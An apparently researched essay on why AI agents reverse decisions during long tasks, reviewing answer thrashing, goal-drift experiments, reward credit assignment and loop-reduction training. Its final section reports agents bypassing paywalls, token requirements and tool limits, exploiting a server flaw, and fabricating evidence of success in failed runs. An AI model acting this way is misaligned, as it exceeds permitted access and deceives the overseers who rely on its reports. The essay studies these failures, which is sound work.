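Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a behavior from training called "answer thrashing," in which the model goes back and forth between two answers. In the card's example, the model has to find the area $S$ of a triangle. It reaches $-\tfrac12 S=-12$, which gives $S=24$, but it writes 48. It then repeatedly notices the mistake, works out 24 and writes 48, protesting that it keeps writing 48 by accident. Its final text correctly derives 24 but gives the answer as 48.

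According to Anthropic, the answer key for this problem was wrong, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48 even though its own arithmetic still gave 24. Researchers traced the 48 it wrote to an internal feature for saying "48" that was already active as the model processed the question.

Anthropic revises this explanation in the card for Mythos Preview. Thrashing also occurred on variable names in code, so the cause can be any memorized sequence, not only a mislabeled answer. *Answer Thrashing*, a web page about the card's examples, describes a case in which the model tried to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault." The model usually recovered, but occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer. Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6.

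Restoring the record or restating the aim wouldn't have helped in the triangle example, because the model's earlier attempts were all in its context and it kept restating the right answer itself. Two learned tendencies favored different outputs, and neither changed. Open conflicts of this kind occur in one transcript in 10,000, which is far too rare to explain the loops in the DeLoop experiments. Milder conflicts might be harder to notice in a transcript.

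### Agents that take up another goal

An early attempt to test models' preferences directly used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) drew sets of six cards from the game Dominion, asked the models which card in each pair they would rather have, and counted the cycles among the answers. GPT-4 had far fewer than GPT-3.5. When asked whether it wanted to remove a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to, and GPT-3.5 didn't.

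Lucassen and colleagues count GPT-4's answer as a sign of greater "preference instability," meaning a readiness to change one's preferences after examining them. That is different from changing them without a reason halfway through a task, which this test couldn't detect because it didn't follow a model's choices over time.

Lucassen and colleagues' reason for concern does involve long tasks. An agent that revises its plans well should reconsider them whenever doing so would change its next action. In another test, they had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 start solving quadratic equations by factoring, which would not work. GPT-4 tended to switch to the quadratic formula at about the points where it recommended switching when asked to reconsider. GPT-3.5 showed no such match. Lucassen and colleagues worry that an agent that becomes good at this will also reconsider its highest-level aims and may drop them.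 In that case, skill at revising plans would itself lead to changes of preference.

Newer models are fairly consistent when they face the same choice repeatedly. Anthropic had Claude models choose between two situations 30 times, varying the wording and order, and Mythos Preview departed from its majority answer 8% of the time. The framing of the question could matter more. Opus 4.6 chose an improvement to its own situation over a minor helpful act 47% of the time when the question was neutral, and 80% when told the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. An agent that answers each version of a question consistently could therefore still reverse its choices if the framing changes during a long run.

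Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents change goals during a run. They had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news articles favoring the other goal, but no order to switch. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions, then return to reducing them directly. They measured goal drift by how much less money the agent put into stocks that served its assigned goal than it did in an undisturbed run.

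The emails and articles caused significantly less drift when the instructions called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions. Even with this wording, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially in the harder version after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 such runs. Agents failed to sell stocks they should have given up more often than they bought new ones they shouldn't have.

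At the end of the runs that combined the goal switch with outside pressure, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini gave an answer other than its assigned goal in a large majority of these runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers are the strongest sign of a real change of aim, but whatever influenced an agent's trades could also have influenced its answer.

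Two further experiments pointed to pattern continuation. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier messages with random strings, drift grew with the number of random messages. However, most of the correlations between drift in this experiment and the original drift weren't statistically significant. An agent that has started to produce nonsense also gets a high drift score, even if it hasn't come to prefer profit.

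In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that newer models hardly drifted in a similar simulation. When these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. In these runs, a full record of earlier actions made the agents behave worse. Most models recovered in a second simulation, where agents sorted patients in an emergency room.

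Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered consistently only when the prompt spelled out that the whole budget, including stocks already held, should be used for the goal. The clearer prompt made little difference to most other models.

Menon and colleagues also changed the instructed goal from profit to emissions partway through a run. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Since the old goal had also come from the prompt, these two may have been continuing the pattern of their earlier trades, or they may not have registered the new instruction. Pattern continuation can therefore keep an agent on one course as well as make it loop, so steady behavior in such a run isn't good evidence of a lasting preference.

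### What counts as a change of preference

In the behaviorist sense, an agent prefers A to B if it chooses A when both are available. By this definition, all five explanations describe preference reversals, because in each case the agent chooses B and later A without having learned anything relevant. Soares uses "wanting" in this sense, and Arike and colleagues likewise make no claims about agents' internal states. An advantage of this approach is that anyone can apply it to a log, and a customer who has paid for two migrations may not care what caused them.

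Others use "preference" for an internal state that ranks outcomes and helps to cause choices. On this view, the model that kept changing a formula back and forth didn't reverse a preference, because the same fixed function produced both edits. An agent that has lost its notes applies the same ranking to less information. In answer thrashing, both tendencies were present throughout. Only the fifth explanation involves a change of preference. The drift experiments come closest to showing one, but an agent could reasonably have treated the emails as new information about what its employer wanted.

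The choice of definition affects what people expect from a repair. Suppose a developer gives an agent a reliable log of its decisions, and the share of runs with a reversal falls from 30% to 5%. A behaviorist can say that the agent's preferences have become more stable. But the log changed only what the agent could see, so the improvement is no reason to expect the agent to resist persuasive emails or to keep its aim in a harness without the log. Teaching an agent to keep its aim under pressure, in turn, wouldn't help it remember which searches it had already made.

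A careful behaviorist can avoid this mistake by saying that the agent's preferences are stable when it has a log and nobody is trying to persuade it. The two sides would then predict the same behavior and disagree mostly about the word "preference". Even so, fewer loops don't show that an agent's aims have become more stable unless we know which cause of looping has gone away.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

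The experiment could start from several hundred saved points at which a coding agent is about to undo a migration it has already completed. The checkpoints in the harness of Zhuang and colleagues could supply them. In every case, both libraries would need to be equally good for the task. From each point, the experimenter would sample the agent's next actions several times with the context unchanged, and several times after each of these changes:

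1. Add an accurate note about the earlier migration and the reasons for it. If the agent now stays with library B, a lost record was probably the cause.
2. Replace the long list of past edits with a short summary of the same facts. If this stops the reversal, the agent was probably continuing a pattern in the text.
3. State that either library is acceptable and that the agent may leave the code as it is. This should work against a bias towards acting.
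4. Give both libraries unfamiliar names throughout, and supply documentation for them. This should weaken trained tendencies attached to the original names.
5. Restate the aim of the task. This should help if the agent has lost sight of the aim but still prefers to follow instructions.

The experimenter would also need to add an irrelevant note of similar length, because any new text might interrupt a pattern. The causes can work together, as they seem to have done in the bug-fixing cycles, so the experimenter should also test the changes in combination. Five changes, each present or absent, give $2^5=32$ combinations.

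To detect a changed preference, the experimenter could instead show the agent two finished programs, one on each library, and have it choose which to submit. The agent would choose once from a saved point early in the run and once from the point just before the reversal, with the first four changes in place both times. Submitting either program requires no editing, so a tendency to edit shouldn't affect the choice. If the agent reliably chose B early on and A later, a changed preference would be the best of the five explanations. The evidence would be stronger if related choices changed in the same way, such as how many steps the agent would give up to have one library instead of the other.

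A false belief could produce the same result. An agent that wrongly concluded during the run that library B was failing its tests would choose A at the later point, even if it had wanted a working program all along. The experimenter would therefore have to show the agent the test results for both programs each time.

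## What training on long tasks changes in the agent

Experiments on a finished agent can show why it reversed a decision, but finding out what training changed requires comparing the same agent before and after training. Most of the evidence comes instead from comparisons of models from different years, or of the effects of different rewards on small models.

### Less repetition, more giving up

METR made an early comparison in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its researchers read random samples of failed runs by two OpenAI models, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 and the later o1, and gave each run one reason for its failure:

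| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Premature abandonment | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition fell from 39% of GPT-4's failures to 6% of o1's, which is unlikely to be chance even in samples this small. The rise in abandonment, from 26% to 50%, is weaker evidence. Since each run has only one label, a fall in one category raises the shares of the others. If the runs that failed through repetition are excluded, abandonment accounts for 8 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (42%) and 16 of o1's 30 (53%). So o1 may have given up only slightly more readily than GPT-4.

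METR adds that o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Harder tasks give an agent more reasons to stop and may also lead to different mistakes. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because OpenAI changed much else between the two models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among an agent's steps, places o1 in a first wave of reinforcement learning that worked on single long answers, such as solutions to math problems. So even if that training reduced repetition, it wasn't mainly training on long tasks with tools.

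*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest equivalent from 2026 and is much larger, covering 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses, all on command-line tasks. The researchers marked the point in each run after which the agent never recovered, and classified what it mostly did from then on. A language model drafted these labels, and two people checked every run. In 18% of runs, the agent gave up almost immediately after that point. In 15%, it kept repeating the same approach, and these runs accounted for 29% of all the steps taken after that point across the 1,184 runs. Repairing the wrong problem used the most steps, occurring in 24% of runs and accounting for 39% of those steps.

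These shares can't be added to METR's series, because METR classified why a run failed, while Zhao and colleagues classified what the agent did once failure was settled. They also can't show whether an agent gave up too early. If an agent stops at once, its run counts as lost even if a few more steps would have saved it.

Their labels for the causes of failure bear more directly on stable aims. The decisive error was ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement in 14.9% of failed runs, and acting on an unverified assumption in 30.7%. Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Before the point of no return, agents responded to an error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. An outcome reward would therefore seem to favor agents that readily change their plans when evidence contradicts those plans.

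### Credit for the detour

In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, each step of attempt $i$ gets this credit:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts at the same task. If six of eight attempts succeed, every step of a success gets about +0.58 and every step of a failure about −1.73. An agent that moves its program to library B and back, and still finishes, gets +0.58 for all 80 wasted steps.

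Several papers from 2026 propose new methods because of this, among them *TRIAGE* (2026), *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) and *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026). But what matters in the end is the average credit over many attempts. Suppose an agent finishes 80% of its attempts without the detour and 60% with it, and half of its attempts contain it. The average reward is 0.7. Leaving out the division by $\sigma_r$, the detour gets +0.3 when the attempt succeeds and −0.7 when it fails, for an average of

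$$0.6(0.3)-0.4(0.7)=-0.10.$$

Training therefore makes the detour less likely, even though it reinforces the detour in most of the attempts that contain it. In general, if a share $q$ of attempts contain the detour, and the agent succeeds with probability $s_1$ in those and $s_0$ in the others, the average credit for the detour is

$$-(1-q)(s_0-s_1).$$

This is zero if the detour never causes the agent to fail, as with occasional removals in the 100-piece task. It is also close to zero if nearly every attempt contains the detour.

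The signal is also noisy. In the example, the average credit becomes as large as its standard error only after about 24 attempts with the detour. If the detour lowered the success rate only from 80% to 78%, this would take about 1,700 attempts. Zhang cites agents that took an average of 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on software problems, so attempts like these use a lot of computing power. An outcome reward can in principle remove any detour that lowers the success rate, but a developer may run out of computing power before it removes the detours that lower it only slightly.

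Discounting penalizes detours directly, but it can also penalize a correct step taken before the detour. *AdaStep* (2026) describes two attempts to buy a product in a simulated online store. Both agents correctly clicked on the requested flavor. One then finished in 8 steps, while the other went back to the search results, browsed more pages and finished in 23. GiGPO, a method that compares actions taken in the same situation, gave the click a credit of 3.33 in the short attempt. In the long one, the click's credit was −1.51 because of what the agent did afterward.

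*TRIAGE* instead has a language model judge each step. The judge decides whether the step made decisive progress, gathered useful information, changed nothing, or was a regression, which means that it damaged earlier work or repeated something without learning anything. Training adds a bonus for the first two and subtracts a penalty for the others, on top of the usual credit for the outcome. The table gives the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), shopping (WebShop) and questions that require searching (Search-QA):

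| Training reward | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outcome only | 79.6% | 70.1% | 43.3% |
| Outcome and step labels | 87.5% | 77.2% | 48.1% |
| Same, without the penalty for regressions | 81.4% | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Same, without the bonus for gathering information | 85.8% | 75.5% | 47.5% |
| Outcome and labels from a judge that doesn't reason first | 76.8% | 65.4% | 45.0% |

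Most of the gain on the first two benchmarks came from penalizing regressions. Completed runs were also 10.4% shorter on ALFWorld and 14.8% shorter on WebShop than after training on the outcome alone. Outcome-only training had evidently left wasted steps that the model could learn to avoid, and removing them raised its success rate. When the judge did not reason first (last row), it missed most regressions in successful runs, and the trained model did worse on two of the benchmarks than one trained without a judge.

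The judge is given at most five steps before and five after the one it is labeling. That is enough to catch a repeated click, but the coding agent's two migrations took 40 steps each. Any such window would show an agent steadily moving code from one library to another, which looks like progress. This kind of judge may therefore miss the reversals that matter most on long tasks.

*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* combines the attempts at a task into one graph of situations and rates each step by how far the next situation is from the goal. This could catch a reversal no matter how many steps later it comes, if a program can recognize that the agent has returned to the same situation. *My FAULT* (2026) uses the agent's own diagnoses of its errors, after checking them, and sets the penalty for an error according to outcomes, so a kind of reversal that never affected success should receive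 little penalty.

None of these labels establishes what a step actually cost. Zhang explains how to measure that. Restore the complete situation $z$ just before the reversal $a$, including the files and the agent's history, and run the agent forward many times with the reversal and many times with an alternative $a'$:

$$\Delta=E[R\mid z,a]-E[R\mid z,a'].$$

If everything after the choice follows the same rules in both sets of runs, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the reversal's effect. Zhang also proves that text logs alone can be compatible with either a positive or a negative effect if something missing from the logs influenced both the choice and the result.

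### Repetition that training creates

Training can also make an agent more repetitive. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on shopping tasks and simple games, including a choice between two gambles and a box-pushing puzzle. In the games, performance usually improved at first and then collapsed. A model playing the gambling game gave varied reasons for its choices early in training, but later repeated the same phrases every time. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap" and suggest that training reinforced whatever phrasing happened to accompany a reward, until the model stopped trying anything else.

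They found warning signs before the collapse. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, different attempts at the same task began to earn nearly equal rewards around training step 40, while the average reward held up until step 90. Their main remedy was to train only on the tasks where rewards varied most between attempts. With one of the algorithms, keeping the top 75% of tasks by this measure delayed the collapse on the frozen lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. They also removed a term that held the model close to its original version, and let training raise the probability of unlikely actions by more in a single update.

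The echo trap differs from the loops in *DeLoop*. An agent in the echo trap repeats the same reasoning from one attempt to the next, but it could complete a task without repeating any action. If anything, such an agent is too consistent. The shopping model didn't collapse, perhaps because it already did well before training.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a version of the problem that the earlier warning signs can miss. A model's reasoning can vary from one attempt to the next and still have nothing to do with the task. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning, measured by its entropy $H$, splits into two parts:

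$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The first part, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. The second measures how much the reasoning still varies when the input is fixed. Developers usually monitor only the second, which can stay high while the first falls to zero. The model then produces varied boilerplate that would fit any task.

Their explanation is that when all attempts at a task earn similar rewards, the reward hardly affects the update. The update then comes mostly from the standard terms that keep a model's outputs varied and the model close to its original version, and those terms push in the same direction whatever the task is. Selecting tasks with more varied rewards again helped. Steady behavior is therefore not enough to show stable aims, because a model that reasons the same way about every task looks steady without steadily pursuing the goal of any of them.

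### Charging for redundant calls

Outcome rewards may even encourage redundant tool calls. According to *LightSearcher* (2025), training that mainly rewards accuracy makes models search more often, because an extra search might improve the answer and isn't penalized. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs by two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools. In 82.8% of the runs, the agent made at least one call that it could have left out or merged with another, and 68.0% of all calls were of this kind. The larger model was only slightly less wasteful than the smaller one. However, these calls were judged redundant in hindsight, and an agent can't know before it searches that the search will find nothing.

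Calls that added no new information were the most common kind of waste but had the weakest association with wrong answers. Repeated calls and unused clues were rarer but more closely associated with wrong answers.

Ye and colleagues therefore charge double for repeats. Before training, they estimate a budget $B$ of calls for each task. The cost of a run is

$$u=\frac{\text{calls}+\text{repeated calls}}{B}+(1-C),$$

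where $C$ is the share of the necessary evidence that the agent found. A successful run then earns

$$R=1+0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big),$$

and $\gamma$ sets how strict the charge is. Take a task with a budget of five calls and $\gamma=1$. An agent that finds all the evidence and succeeds in five calls earns 1. With two extra calls it earns about 0.81, and if those two are repeats, about 0.67. A success always earns more than 0.5 and a failure always less, so the agent can't gain by giving up, as it could with the step cost in the 100-piece task.

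This protection matters because penalties on tool calls often train agents to avoid even the calls they need. In one comparison, Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a more conventional efficiency reward, and partway through training it moved toward making no calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can produce agents that avoid tools instead of learning when they need them. Other methods try to penalize only unnecessary calls. *LightSearcher* penalizes extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge, and *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each call was necessary.

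Ye and colleagues' method produces two settings from one training run, one that makes fewer calls and one that makes more calls to succeed more often. They tested both settings on GAIA with three sizes of model. In five of the six cases, the trained model solved more tasks than the original with fewer calls, and in the sixth it matched the original's success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. On four other sets of questions, the largest and smallest models kept or improved their success rates while making fewer calls, but the middle one solved fewer questions at both settings, so the training can also remove useful work.

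### What an agent has learned when it loops less

A lower loop rate could mean that the agent stops sooner, uses its records better, relies more on a written plan, or has developed steadier aims. Most training experiments report success rates and run lengths, which aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Stopping sooner explains a good part of the improvement in *DeLoop*, where the trained version of Qwen3-8B took about a third as many steps as the untrained one. Another result supports this explanation. When the harness deleted old messages without summarizing them, the untrained model looped in 65.3% of tasks and the trained one in at most 12.8%. Better use of records can't explain much of that drop, because neither model could consult the deleted messages.

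There is also some evidence that the trained model uses memory better. Chen and colleagues found that 29.9% of the model's repeated calls returned something new before training, and 69.8% did afterward. That share would probably have stayed about the same if the model had simply done less of everything. They also gave a version trained on several kinds of tasks the ledger of past actions, which hadn't reduced loops in the untrained model. That version looped in 11.3% of tasks, compared with 62.7% before training, and its success rate was 5.7 percentage points higher. The model may have learned to read the ledger, although its loop rate also fell with every other form of memory they tried.

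Researchers can test whether an agent depends on a written plan by removing the plan. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, had the open model Llama-3.1-70B write a step-by-step plan early in a household task. They then replayed the same actions and observations with and without the plan in the history, and compared the model's internal activations just before each action. The difference averaged 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the activations point in the same direction.

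The plan's direct influence thus seemed to fade after a single action. But by then the model had acted on the plan and explained its reasons. Both versions of the history included those explanations, so the version without the plan still contained some of its content. The two histories also differed in length. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over later steps instead of shrinking.

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when a harness actually deletes old messages, with 150 runs for each condition:

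| What the agent could see | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and four recent messages | 22.0% |
| The same, and the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, and occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Mehta and Datta say that the drop in performance can't be attributed to the loss of the plan. Deleting messages also removed actions and observations, and putting the plan back didn't help. The table therefore doesn't support Chen and colleagues, who cite this work as evidence that removing plans sharply hurts performance. The agent seems to have needed a record of what it had done and seen more than a statement of its plan. For the coding agent, a note to "move to library B" may not help much without a record that the move is complete and the tests passed. This experiment used a single model, so it can't show whether training on long tasks makes agents more or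 less dependent on such records.

Steadier aims are the hardest of the four to establish. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between two possible outcomes at a time, and found that larger models' choices fit a single utility function more closely. But comparing models of different sizes can't isolate the effect of training one model on long tasks. The models also made each choice in a separate prompt, with no work in between during which a preference could change. And because a model has to pick one outcome from each pair, two outcomes that it doesn't rank can look the same as two that it values equally.

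A direct test would need three versions of one model: the original, one trained on long tasks, and one trained for the same amount of time on short tasks. Each version would choose between the same two finished programs early in a task and again late in it, which could reveal a changed preference. If only the version trained on long tasks made the same choice both times, that training would probably have made its preferences more stable. If both trained versions did, the length of the tasks would not be the reason. All three would have to continue from the same saved points, since an agent that finishes sooner has less time to change its mind.

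### Persistence past a restriction

An agent can also keep pursuing its aim when it should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its own page-fetching tool. In other cases, it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

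The workarounds fit Soares's description of wanting, in which an agent meets an obstacle and turns back toward its target. The description does not distinguish a broken tool, which an agent should work around, from a paywall, which it should respect. But the cases are weak evidence about stable preferences. Claude may have treated the limit as a technical fault, or habitually tried another route after a failed request. Submitting the sensitive form may not have involved persistence, since an agent can submit a form simply because that is the next step of its task.

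An outcome reward could encourage an agent to get around restrictions when it should stop. Suppose a training task requires data behind a paywall and the grader checks only the final answer. An agent that gets around the paywall earns 1, while one that stops and reports it earns 0, the same as one that gives up out of carelessness. Training would then reduce justified stopping along with premature abandonment.

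Agents also sometimes report false success instead of stopping. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no return. The benchmark's tests inspect the final state of the environment, so false reports received no credit. A grader that relied on the agent's own account could reward them.

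Developers could give some credit, $c$, for stopping and reporting a problem. But an agent that expects to succeed with probability $p$ would then do better to stop whenever $p<c$. With a credit of 0.3, it would abandon every legitimate task it had less than a 30% chance of completing. To avoid this, the grader would have to give the credit only when a restriction actually blocked the task, and take the reward away from an agent that got around the restriction. That requires checking how the agent reached its result, which an outcome reward does not do.
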